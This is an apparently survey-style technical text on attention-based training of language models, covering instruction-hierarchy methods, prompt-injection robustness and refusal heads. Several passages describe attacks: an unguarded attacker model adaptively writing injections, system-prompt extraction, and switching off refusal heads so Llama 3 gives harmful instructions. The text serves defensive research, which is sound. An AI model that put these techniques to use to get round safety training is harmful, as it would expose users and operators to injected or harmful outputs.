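Reinforcement learning provides a target for attention without annotators, because the model's own attention while writing correct answers can serve as the target. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

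GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, although some tokens matter more than others. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to pick out the important ones, multiplying the advantage by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens that receive the most attention from later tokens. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B reached 60.4% on an arithmetic puzzle, compared with 52.6% with plain GRPO and 55.0% when the extra weight went to random tokens. The method uses attention only to select tokens, and nothing in the loss trains the model to attend differently.

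Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, put the attention weights themselves into the loss. For each token $t$ of an answer, they average the last layer's attention weights over all heads, which gives one distribution $p_t$ over the earlier tokens. They treat this distribution as a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for the probabilities with which a system chooses its actions. The attention term is

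$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[A_t \cdot D_{\text{JS}}\big(p_t^{\theta}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{old}}\big)\right]$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage, $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is the attention from when the model wrote the answer, and $p_t^{\theta}$ is the attention that the current weights produce for the same answer. $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69.

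Suppose the model gave 0.6 of its attention to the image while writing an answer, and later updates have lowered this to 0.5. If the answer was good, the advantage is positive, so reducing the divergence lowers the loss, and training moves the share back toward 0.6. A bad answer has a negative advantage, so training moves the share further from 0.6, toward 0.4.

So a positive advantage can only restore attention that the model already had. It works as a brake on change and can't lead the model to a part of the image that it overlooked. A negative advantage does produce change, but with no destination. The gradient of the divergence makes this clear:

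$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{JS}}}{\partial p_t^{\theta}(i)} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2\,p_t^{\theta}(i)}{p_t^{\theta}(i) + p_t^{\text{old}}(i)}$$

Right after the model writes its answers, the two distributions are equal, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The attention term has no effect until the rest of the loss has changed the weights. After that, a bad answer pushes attention further in whatever direction it has already moved.

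Li, Qu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 51,200 questions, with eight answers to each. The model trained with the attention term beat the one trained with plain GRPO on all eight image benchmarks. It scored 73.3 against 68.6 on V*, which asks about small details in large images. It also scored 86.4 against 81.7 on chart questions and 71.7 against 67.9 on VizWiz, a test of real-world visual questions.

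Much of this lead exists because plain GRPO made the model worse than the original on six of the eight benchmarks. The model trained with the attention term beat the original by 2.6 points on V*, 2.4 on charts and 0.5 on VizWiz. Anything that limits how much training changes the model would be expected to help in this way, by preserving abilities that reinforcement learning erodes.

The attention term beat GRPO on six of seven video benchmarks, including LongVideoBench (60.1 against 57.9) and NExT-QA (74.1 against 70.7). It scored lower on the seventh, Video-MMMU, which tests expert knowledge (48.6 against 49.7).

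A variant that answers without writing out its reasoning did even better on some video tests, scoring 76.2 on NExT-QA and 65.1 on Video-MME. Li, Qu and colleagues see this as a sign of how much attention training can do by itself. But they compare the variant with a GRPO model that does write out its reasoning, so the gain may come from dropping the reasoning.

An independent retest by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Perception or Reasoning?*, had less favourable results. It applied the same kind of loss to attention over image tokens in two newer models, Qwen3-VL-2B and 4B. Training with this loss roughly tied with GRPO, averaging 46.1 against 46.5 on the smaller model and 57.3 against 57.0 on the larger. On PerceptionBench, the most direct test of visual perception, it scored slightly lower than GRPO on both models.

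Yang and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A model can attend to the right part of an image and still get the arithmetic wrong. The reward is then low, so the loss pushes attention away from that part.

Their alternative pulls the attention of below-average answers toward that of the best answer in each group, counting only image tokens, and never pushes attention away. This raised the averages to 49.4 and 59.5. On the smaller model, a version that covered all tokens scored 47.9. Replacing the best answer in that version with a random one from the group lowered the score to 45.5, below plain GRPO. A good answer's attention therefore seems to be a useful target, at least when another attempt at the same question has succeeded.

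### A teacher with the solution

A model may fail every attempt at a hard problem, so *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026) takes its training target from a teacher, a copy of the model that has the correct solution in its prompt. The method is called On-Policy Attention Self-Distillation. It is "on-policy" because the model being trained, the student, learns from its own attempts, and "self-distillation" because the teacher and student start as the same model.

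The student first writes an attempt from the problem alone. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, then processes the problem, the solution and the student's attempt. At each token of the attempt, the method records the teacher's probabilities for the next token and its attention, averaged over the heads of the last layer. An earlier method trained the student only on the next-token probabilities, and Arib and colleagues also train it on the teacher's attention.

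The student can't copy the teacher's attention directly, because some of it falls on the solution, which isn't in the student's prompt. The method deletes that part and rescales the remainder to sum to one. If $V_t$ is the set of tokens that the student has available at step $t$, the target is

$$\tilde A_t^{T}(i) = \frac{A_t^{T}(i)}{\sum_{j \in V_t} A_t^{T}(j)}, \qquad i \in V_t$$

In an invented example, the teacher gives 0.60 of its attention to the solution, 0.24 to a condition in the problem, 0.12 to an earlier step of the attempt and 0.04 to everything else. Removing the solution leaves 0.40, and dividing the remaining weights by 0.40 gives a target of 0.60 for the condition, 0.30 for the earlier step and 0.10 for the rest. The condition still gets twice as much as the earlier step. If the student's own attention is 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target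 is about 0.07, and training moves attention from the rest of the text to the condition.

The solution still affects the target after its tokens are removed, because a teacher that has seen the solution may attend to different earlier steps than it would otherwise. Arib and colleagues also prove that the rescaled target is the closest to the teacher's full attention of all the distributions the student could have. But the rescaling hides how much attention was deleted. If the teacher gives 95% of its attention to the solution, the target comes entirely from the other 5%, yet it counts as much in the loss as any other target.

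The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

where the first term compares the next-token probabilities of teacher and student, and the second is the average divergence between the student's attention and the target. Arib and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on four mathematics contests, the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with 12 attempts at each problem.

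| Model | Before this training | Token term only | Token and attention terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.8 | 29.0 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.8 | 42.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6 | 49.5 | 55.4 |

Adding the attention term to token-only training raised the three models' scores by 5.0, 8.4 and 6.0 points. The 8.4-point gain is partly an artefact, because token-only training had made the 4B model worse than the original. Compared with the original models, the full method gained 5.3, 4.0 and 7.9 points. Two further training runs on the 4B model gave almost the same average, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck in training.

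### Better attention or shorter answers?

Arib and colleagues think the student learned to return to the right earlier steps. The attention term may also have helped as regularisation, by keeping training from moving the model too far or in harmful directions.

This is clearest in the length of the answers. During token-only training of the 4B model, the average answer grew from 1,100 to 6,100 tokens, while accuracy on the training problems fell to between 50% and 60%. With the attention term, answers stayed between 1,000 and 1,600 tokens and accuracy stayed between 70% and 80%. On the contest problems, words such as "wait" and "maybe" became 71% more common per answer after token-only training, but only 4% more common with the attention term.

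The main test cut answers off at about 16,000 tokens, which put long answers at a disadvantage. When Arib and colleagues raised the limit to 28,000, the attention term's lead on the 4B model shrank from 8.4 points to 6.3, and at 38,000 it was 5.8. The cutoff therefore seems to explain about 30% of the lead, and perhaps more if some answers still hit the 38,000-token limit.

One candidate is the frozen teacher. Because it is a copy of the original model, pulling the student's attention toward it also keeps the student close to its starting point. The two had little distance to close. On the 4B model, the divergence between them averaged 0.0055 over the first 20 training steps and 0.0029 over the last 20. For comparison, an even split of attention between two tokens and a 60–40 split differ by about 0.005. (An attention sink could make the two look more alike than they are, since the target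 includes the first token, and a large share on that token in both would hide differences elsewhere.)

The best evidence that the attention target contains useful information comes from training on the attention term alone. When Arib and colleagues dropped the token term, the 1.7B model's score rose 2.2 points, from 28.8 before training to 31.0. It would have stayed at 28.8 if the attention term only prevented the token term from doing harm. However, the token term alone gained 0.3 points and the two terms together gained 5.3, so about half of the improvement appears only when they are combined. This would be expected if preventing harm were the attention term's main effect.

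The target also didn't have to be very accurate. In one experiment on the 1.7B model, the method moved all the attention that the teacher had given to the solution onto the part of the prompt that teacher and student shared, in proportion to the teacher's attention there. This gave the prompt too much weight relative to the student's own attempt, and the model scored 31.4. When the method shuffled which shared tokens received this attention, the model scored 32.2. It scored 34.0 with the normal target, so accuracy helped, but the partly random shuffled target still kept about 60% of the gain over token-only training.

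The remaining ablations (experiments that vary one part of a method at a time) fit either explanation. On the 1.7B model, the average was 33.8 with a weight of 0.25 on the attention term, 34.0 with 0.5, 32.9 with 1 and 31.8 with 2. Arib and colleagues infer that attention works best as a supplement to the token term, but most regularisers also have a best strength and do harm beyond it.

Supervising more layers didn't help either. The average fell from 34.0 with the last layer alone to 32.5 with the last two and 31.0 with the last three. Yang and colleagues also got their best results from the last layer, and much worse ones from supervising 16 or more. This may suggest that copying good attention isn't valuable in itself, but the way the targets were built could also explain it. Both papers average over all the heads in a layer, which blurs together heads with different functions, and a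 blurred target may do more harm in the middle of a model than at the end. The last layer is also an odd place to supervise attention, because the hidden states are thoroughly mixed by then.

Arib and colleagues don't report two experiments that would help separate the explanations. The first is to train with the same attention loss but a teacher that doesn't have the solution. If the student improved just as much, the solution would have contributed nothing through attention, and the gain would be regularisation. The second is to apply the suppression test from *Attend to Evidence* to the earlier steps that the teacher emphasises. If the student had learned to use those steps, blocking its attention to them should hurt its performance more than blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere, and the difference should be larger than before training.

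## Training a model to give instructions priority

Most developers who want a model to put system instructions first train it on examples of the right behaviour, without using a loss to control how its attention changes. Zeng and colleagues call this kind of fine-tuning the mainstream way to teach an instruction hierarchy. Other methods change the input format or limit training to a few attention heads. All of these methods can alter attention, but few of the experiments test whether that change causes the improvement in behaviour.

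### Training on conflicting instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues introduced this approach in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because the model can follow text from an unknown website as readily as instructions from its developer. To prevent this, they proposed giving instructions different levels of priority, as operating systems give programs different levels of access. According to the summary in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), they generated lower-level instructions that either agreed or conflicted with higher-level ones, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore those that conflicted.

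Many later papers use the same method with different examples or a different loss. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy from three levels to five and makes the loss depend on how serious a violation is. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each to produce the preferred and rejected responses.

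Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, applied reinforcement learning to GPT-5-Mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Their hierarchy runs from system to developer to user to tool. If $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$ is the set of responses that the higher levels allow, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set that satisfies the instructions at level $i$, then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

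If the system message requires English, a user's request for short answers further limits how the model can respond, but a request for French has no effect.

A language model writes a skeleton for each training task in advance. The skeleton contains a high-priority instruction (for example, to include the word "kiwi" or never to reveal a PIN), an empty slot for a low-priority message, and a Python program that grades the response. The program checks only whether the response follows the high-priority instruction, so it remains valid whatever message fills the slot.

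During training, a second model without safety guardrails acts as the attacker. It writes a message for the slot, tests it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it based on the grade, up to a fixed number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then writes several responses to the final message, and their grades serve as rewards. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it adapts them to GPT-5-Mini as GPT-5-Mini improves.

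The tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict between instructions, so a low reward usually means the model prioritized the wrong instruction. A model could still earn high rewards by refusing whenever it sees a password. To prevent this, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

Average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text such as a web page or a tool's output, robustness rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it rose only from 88% to 91%. Guo and colleagues also paid people for successful attacks and let them revise their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and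 52 against the trained model.

Robustness in conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86% after training. The model got slightly worse at ordinary conversation, with its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model falling from 71% to 66%.

Without the harmless look-alike tasks, average robustness was slightly higher (95.7%), but the helpfulness score on safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77. A method can therefore look better on robustness simply because the model refuses too much.

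These results show that the training works, even on kinds of attack that it didn't include. But they all concern behaviour, so they don't show whether the trained model attends more to system messages or uses the same attention differently.

### Marking the source of each token

A model trained on conflicts still has to work out where each piece of text came from, usually by relying on special markers around each message. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that these markers are only a few tokens, so their signal may fade over a long document, and that attackers who learn what the markers are may be able to exploit them.

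Their method attaches the source to every token instead. Before the first layer, the model adds a learned vector $g$ to each token's initial vector $e_j$:

$$x_j = e_j + g_{\text{source}(j)}$$

There is one such vector for each of four sources: the system, the user, outside data and the model's own output. The application assigns the source, so an attacker can't change it by writing different text. The four vectors are the only new parameters, and they train together with the rest of the model.

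The attention formula shows how this could affect attention. If we ignore normalization and the encoding of token positions, the product of query and key in the first layer becomes

$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot W_K e_j + q_i \cdot W_K\, g_{\text{source}(j)}$$

where $W_K$ is the matrix that produces keys. For a given query, the last term is the same for all tokens from one source. A head can therefore learn to raise the scores of the whole system message, much like the manual boost in the "Answer in English" example. But the added vector also passes through the matrix that produces values. A head could instead learn to copy the fact that a token came from the system message, without attending to it any more than before.

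Company restrictions prevented Wallace and colleagues from sharing their 2024 training data, so Wu and colleagues built their own version. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters on the same data with and without the source vectors. The vectors raised average robustness by up to 15.75% against instructions hidden in data, and by up to 18.68% on a broader set of attacks that included harmful requests and attempts to extract the system prompt. Every conversation had a single turn, and the hidden-instruction tests used a narrow criterion, counting a response as robust if it didn't contain the word "hacked".

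The training data were the same, so the gains are good evidence that the source vectors help, but the comparison can't separate an effect on attention weights from an effect on values.

### LLMON and attention by layer

Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, put much more detail into the prompt. LLMON, a tagging format from IBM, puts each instruction, document and tool result in its own block with its own identifier. An execution block names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. The model should treat retrieved documents and tool results only as material to read, even if they contain commands. The tags use reserved tokens, so nobody can write them in ordinary text.

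Shbita and colleagues trained two of IBM's Granite models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 4.4 million examples in this format. Some examples included up to three extra instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data that the execution block didn't name, which left the correct answer unchanged. Another 130,000 examples contained a planted malicious instruction. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, followed by a short final stage on about 1,000 pairs of responses to tool results with injected instructions.

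On a benchmark with instructions hidden in text, attacks on the 3B model succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 100% for a version trained on an ordinary chat format. With instructions hidden in tool results, the rates were 5.6% and 99.2%. Rates for the 8B model fell similarly, to 0.02% and 3.1%, but its mathematics score was 79.6 instead of 84.1.

IBM's own security team reported less success. The 3B model resisted 84.6% of indirect attacks, where the malicious instruction sits in the data, but only 37.1% of attacks that came directly from the user and 28.0% of attacks spread over several turns. This is to be expected from the format, because when the user is the attacker, the malicious text is the instruction the model is meant to carry out.

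To see what had changed inside the 3B model, Shbita and colleagues used prompts with several competing instructions and measured attention from the last generated token. Their instruction focus ratio is the share of attention to instructions that goes to the one named in the execution block:

$$\text{focus} = \frac{A(\text{named instruction})}{A(\text{named instruction}) + A(\text{other instructions})}$$

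Here $A$ is the total attention weight on a stretch of text. They also measured leakage, the share of all measured attention that goes to unnamed instructions and data. The table gives both as percentages for the LLMON model and the chat-format model.

| Layer | Focus, LLMON | Focus, chat format | Leakage, LLMON | Leakage, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 86.5 | 25.8 | 8.6 | 44.9 |
| 28 | 87.2 | 37.7 | 6.3 | 34.9 |
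| 31 | 63.8 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 40.6 |
| 34 | 75.8 | 26.3 | 6.4 | 47.2 |
| 39 (last) | 28.0 | 17.2 | 13.7 | 39.7 |

The leakage figures may be unreliable, because one of them doesn't fit the definition of leakage. In one plotted example, two unnamed instructions took 69% of the chat-format model's attention at layer 31, but the paper reports its leakage there as 50%.

The difference in focus is large and varies by layer. In the plotted example, the models looked alike through the first 20 layers and differed from layer 22 onward, though much of the gap had closed by the last layer. This is another reason to doubt attention losses that supervise only the last layer.

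The comparison is less informative about security. The chat-format model had never trained on the tags, so it could not identify which instruction the execution block had selected. Its low focus shows that a model has to learn the format, but is little evidence about why attacks fail. The extra instructions in these prompts were also harmless. Shbita and colleagues say that they establish a correlation, not a causal mechanism. A useful next step would be to run injection attacks while blocking attention to the named instruction in layers 25 to 34, with an equal block elsewhere as a control.

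### Updating only selected heads

Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget the Enjoin*, restrict which weights the training can change. Their method, FocalLoRA, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, so their product has the same size as $W$ but far fewer trainable numbers.

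FocalLoRA first compares each head's attention on ordinary prompts with its attention on prompts where the system and user instructions conflict. It combines several measures of the difference into one score and selects the heads that respond most strongly to conflict. It then trains corrections to those heads' query and key matrices, using a loss that favours attention to system tokens. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Shi and colleagues report a 35.52% increase in compliance with system instructions after tuning about 1.5 million of the parameters (0.0188%).

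FocalLoRA's design provides unusually good evidence that changing attention changes behaviour. Queries and keys affect the output only through attention scores, so if behaviour improves when nothing else has changed, the changed attention must be the cause. The improvement may not come from extra attention to the system message, however, because the selected heads may also have stopped attending to something that made behaviour worse.

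It is less certain that FocalLoRA reliably improves behaviour. *HIPO* (2026), which proposes a competing method based on reinforcement learning, tested it on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When instructions conflicted, all five models scored lower on system compliance with FocalLoRA than without it. The smallest drop was from 0.562 to 0.553, on Qwen3 1.7B, and the largest was from 0.614 to 0.518, on Llama 3.2 3B. The reported uncertainties are about 0.03 to 0.05, so the smaller drops could be noise, but none of the results suggests a gain.

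The competing method scored 0.68 to 0.70. Its developers had less reason to tune FocalLoRA well than their own method, and they used different models and tests from Shi and colleagues. Even so, I would not count on a gain near 35% on a new model without testing it first.

*Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) selects layers where conflict-sensitive heads are common, mainly in the middle of the network, and applies LoRA to the query, key, value and output matrices of those layers. Training then compares pairs of responses and gives more weight to tokens where these heads are most involved. Because the value and output matrices change too, an improvement can't be credited to attention weights alone.

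### Spreading refusal over more heads

When a behavior depends mostly on a few attention heads, a developer can tune those heads with little compute, but an attacker also needs to disable fewer heads to remove the behavior. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that refusal of harmful requests was vulnerable in this way in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

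They started from the refusal direction $r$, the average hidden state on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. They then scored each head by how much its output $O_h$ at the last token of the prompt lies along that direction:

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Switching off the highest-scoring heads made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. With 50 of its 1,024 heads off, Llama 3 gave detailed instructions in response to a request it had previously refused. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) lowered the combined score of the eight most important heads.

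Attention Head-level Dropout is a defence that switches off each head with a probability of 50% during training on harmful requests. It doubles the output of the remaining heads to keep the average size the same. Because any head may be off, the model has to learn to refuse with whichever ones remain. The harmful examples are 256 requests paired with the model's own responses. The method also trains on harmless requests, with all heads on, to preserve the model's other abilities.

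Huang and colleagues tested the four models against four kinds of jailbreak. The original models gave harmful responses 38% to 100% of the time. After training, the rate was at most 4% in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and jailbreak. The other two rates were 21% and 8%, both on Qwen2. Refusal rates on harmless requests that look harmful changed by less than 2.5 percentage points, so the models weren't simply refusing everything.

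Harmful responses also increased much more slowly when Huang and colleagues switched off the top-scoring heads again. This intervention shows that the trained models depend less on a small group of heads. It doesn't prove that the function is spread across more heads, because the feed-forward networks could now perform part of it. The result also concerns what heads write to the hidden state and doesn't show whether they attend to different text.

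The main results compare the trained models only with the originals. Some of the protection may therefore come from extra training on harmful requests rather than from the dropout. Comparing the trained models with ones given the same training but no dropout would show how much the dropout contributes.

If the method does spread refusal across more heads, it could also make some forms of steering harder. If a developer edited a few heads to strengthen refusal, each edit would presumably have a smaller effect.

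### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken an instruction

The methods so far aim to increase an instruction's influence, but Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, found that ordinary fine-tuning can reduce it. They studied agents, models that carry out a task in steps, in text environments for household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

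The researchers first replaced the task description with "xxxx" in the middle of a task and told the models that they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81% of responses in ALFWorld, 37% in ScienceWorld and 95% in WebShop. It was especially likely to act when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In ALFWorld, it acted in 99.7% of these cases, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination.

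Liu and colleagues measured attention in seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on recorded demonstrations from one environment at a time, for 800 updates. At each checkpoint, they ran the same 500 prompts and responses through the model, so any change in attention came from changes in the weights. They averaged the attention from response tokens to each token of the task description over all heads and layers.

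After training, attention to the task description fell overall, and attention to the latest observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, most heads attended less to the task description. The median share of heads with a decrease was 77%.

A plausible reason is that the situation alone is often enough to predict the next action. If an agent has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, the demonstration probably continues with putting the book on the shelf. A model can predict this without using the task description, and the loss is just as low.

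A model can attend less directly to the task and still use it just as much, because later tokens can carry the same information. To measure use of the task, Liu and colleagues kept the situation fixed, swapped in a task for which the recorded action was wrong, and counted how often the model took that action anyway. This rate rose during training in 20 of the 21 combinations. For Llama 3.1 8B in ALFWorld, it went from 3% to 43%.

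The swap is an intervention on the prompt. It shows that training reduced the task description's influence on the next action, but not that lower attention was the cause. The detailed figures give some reason to doubt that it was, because the two exceptions are different combinations. On WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B repeated the wrong action more often (18%, up from 2%) even though only 48% of its heads gave the task less attention. Qwen3-4B repeated it slightly less often, although 65% of its heads gave the task less attention. This isn't decisive, because the share of heads doesn't measure how much attention decreased. Liu and colleagues call the association descriptive.

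Both trends continued even after Qwen3-8B was trained on demonstrations that restated the task before every action. In one case, the model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe and then put a phone in a drawer.

Their remedy compares how well the model predicts the same response under two tasks. Let $L_{\text{src}}$ be the loss on a recorded response with the original task in the prompt, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ the loss with a similar but different task. If the model uses the task description, the recorded response should be harder to predict under the wrong task, which makes the ratio $\rho = L_{\text{rep}}/L_{\text{src}}$ larger. The method, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood, penalises any fall in this ratio below its value before training, $\rho_0$:

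$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + 0.3\,\max\big(0,\ \ln \rho_0 - \ln \rho\big)$$

Suppose the losses start at 1.0 and 1.5, so $\rho_0$ is 1.5. Training lowers them to 0.20 and 0.22. The model now predicts the response well under either task, the ratio is 1.1, and the penalty is $0.3 \times 0.31 = 0.09$. To remove the penalty, the model has to become worse at predicting the response under the wrong task, or better under the right one.

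On task types left out of training, average success rose from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. On ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B scored 32.3% when the wrong replacement tasks were similar to the originals, 24.7% when they were random, and 25.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. Random tasks are probably too easy to distinguish from the originals to teach the model much.

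With the penalty, Qwen3-8B also attended more to the task description and repeated wrong actions less often. But the loss contains no attention term. It rewards the model for distinguishing tasks, which may explain both changes.

### Adjustable adherence

An instruction hierarchy determines which instruction a model follows when instructions conflict. *DIAL* (2026) instead trains a control for how strongly a model follows one instruction, such as "Keep it short." The model's weights stay frozen, and a small trained adapter edits its hidden states. DIAL is an activation-level method because it acts on those states, but the adapter has to learn what each level of adherence means.

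The training target comes from running the frozen model twice, with the instruction in the prompt and without it. For an adherence level $\alpha$, the target probability of each next token is

$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the target is the ordinary prompted model's distribution. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the instruction raises the probability of one from 10% to 40%. At $\alpha = 0.5$ that token's target probability is about 21%, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is 80%.

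The adapter works at a single layer. The current hidden state attends to stored hidden states from the instruction and to the 16 most recent edited states, using that layer's own frozen query, key and value matrices. From the result, the adapter predicts a direction $u$ and a threshold $\tau$, and edits the hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h + \max\big(0,\ \tau(\alpha) - u \cdot h\big)\,u$$

The edit leaves the hidden state unchanged if it already lies far enough along $u$. Otherwise, the edit moves the state only as far as the threshold, and a further step adjusts the state's length. A steering vector would make the same edit whether or not the model already followed the instruction.

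During training, the edited model generates responses at random levels between 0.5 and 2. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the target, so nobody has to write or label example responses. On Gemma-2-9B, the adapter has 20.6 million parameters and took about four hours to train on one graphics processor.

The control works over a wide range. When the instruction was to express a concept such as Shakespearean style, Gemma's average score on a 0-to-2 scale rose smoothly from 0.20 at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 1.42 at $\alpha = 2$, compared with 1.29 for ordinary prompting. The adapter kept 96% to 99% of the model's normal speed in the main test software, while computing the two-run target directly kept only 41% to 86%.

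The adapter does less well on instructions that a program can check, such as "Respond in JSON." Gemma satisfied 9.6% of these instructions when they were left out of the prompt and no adapter was used, 53.8% with the adapter alone at its strongest setting, and 72.8% with the instruction in the prompt. Combining the prompt instruction with the adapter at $\alpha = 1$ raised this to 76.9%. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the adapter to the prompt instruction slightly lowered the score at every adapter strength.

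When the adapter works alone, the instruction isn't in the model's prompt, so only the adapter attends to it. The gains on these tests therefore show that an instruction can have more influence without the model itself attending more to its tokens. When the instruction is also in the prompt, the edits could change attention in later layers, but the main experiments don't measure this. They also don't test conflicting instructions, so it is unclear whether a high adherence level would protect a system instruction from a user who contradicts it.

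## Raising attention to marked text while the model runs

DIAL's adapter takes hours to train. Users can give one sentence of a prompt more influence with quicker methods, without changing the model. Emphasis marks require access only to the prompt, and Selective Prompt Anchoring requires only the model's output scores. PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost require access to the attention computation.

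### Emphasis marks

Users can try to emphasize parts of a prompt with punctuation or formatting tags, as writers do for human readers. In *It Is Not About What You Say*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) tested this on reading comprehension, where a model answers a question about a passage. They put asterisks, quotation marks, or tags containing the word "mark" or "emphasize" around the passage, the question or both. The main tests used four older models with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters.

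Emphasis raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 47.3% (a figure that includes the more elaborate method PASTA), but the effect varied widely. With the question before the passage, GPT-J scored 33.3% on one dataset without marks, 69.0% with "emphasize" tags around the passage and 26.9% with asterisks. However, putting the passage first raised the unmarked score to 64.5%, so the tags may mostly have made up for an awkward prompt. With the passage first, tagging the question cut the accuracy of Falcon-7B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, from 39.8% to 12.6%.

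The marks don't seem to work by raising attention. In GPT-2 Large, replacing asterisks around the question with "mark" tags raised accuracy from 22.1% to 35.4%, while average attention to the question fell slightly. Replacing asterisks around the passage with quotation marks more than doubled attention to the passage but lowered accuracy from 44.9% to 41.2%. These averages cover all heads and layers, so they could hide changes in the few heads that matter.

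Marking text with punctuation worked less well for instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that putting asterisks around a request for JSON reduced the share of valid JSON from LLaMA-7B from 60.0% to 18.6%, and quotation marks reduced it to 4.6%. LLaMA-7B had not been trained to follow instructions, and it may have treated the marks as part of the text to continue.

Telling the model that an instruction matters works a little better. Zeng and colleagues added "You must always follow this constraint." to system messages that conflicted with the user's request. In one set of prompts, compliance with the system message rose from 6.6% to 10.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.9% to 31.7% in the 70B version, though the larger model still followed the user most of the time.

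### Selective Prompt Anchoring

Marks fail unpredictably because the model has to interpret them. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (Tian and Zhang, 2024) measures how much the marked text affects each next token and then amplifies that effect.

Their method runs the model twice for every token it writes. The first run uses the full prompt. The second replaces the marked tokens with meaningless placeholders, which keeps all other tokens in position. If $z$ is the vector of output scores from the full prompt and $z_{\text{mask}}$ the vector from the masked one, the new scores are

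$$z' = z + (\omega - 1)(z - z_{\text{mask}})$$

At $\omega = 1$ nothing changes. Larger values push the scores further in the direction in which the marked text already moves them.

Suppose that, for the prompt in which the system message is "Answer in English" and the user asks for French, the model gives "La" a score of 3.0 and "The" a score of 2.8, so the reply will start in French. With the system instruction masked, the scores are 3.2 and 2.0. The instruction therefore lowers "La" by 0.2 and raises "The" by 0.8. At $\omega = 1.25$ the method adds a quarter of each difference to the full-prompt scores, giving 2.95 for "La" and 3.0 for "The", so the reply starts in English.

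In terms of probabilities, this is the mixture that DIAL's adapter learns to imitate, except that DIAL removes the instruction instead of masking it. Tian and Zhang derive the formula as an approximation, assuming that the output scores change linearly with the marked text's strength, along the line through the two points they can measure. The line may not stay accurate beyond those points, and performance falls when $\omega$ is too large. A value of 1.25 helped in all their settings.

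The method doesn't change attention, although Tian and Zhang present it as a simulation of attention steering. This is an advantage because comparing the two runs captures the marked text's full effect on the next token, including its indirect effect through later tokens that carry its content, without assuming that attention weights reflect influence. However, the method requires the complete output scores, which commercial services rarely return.

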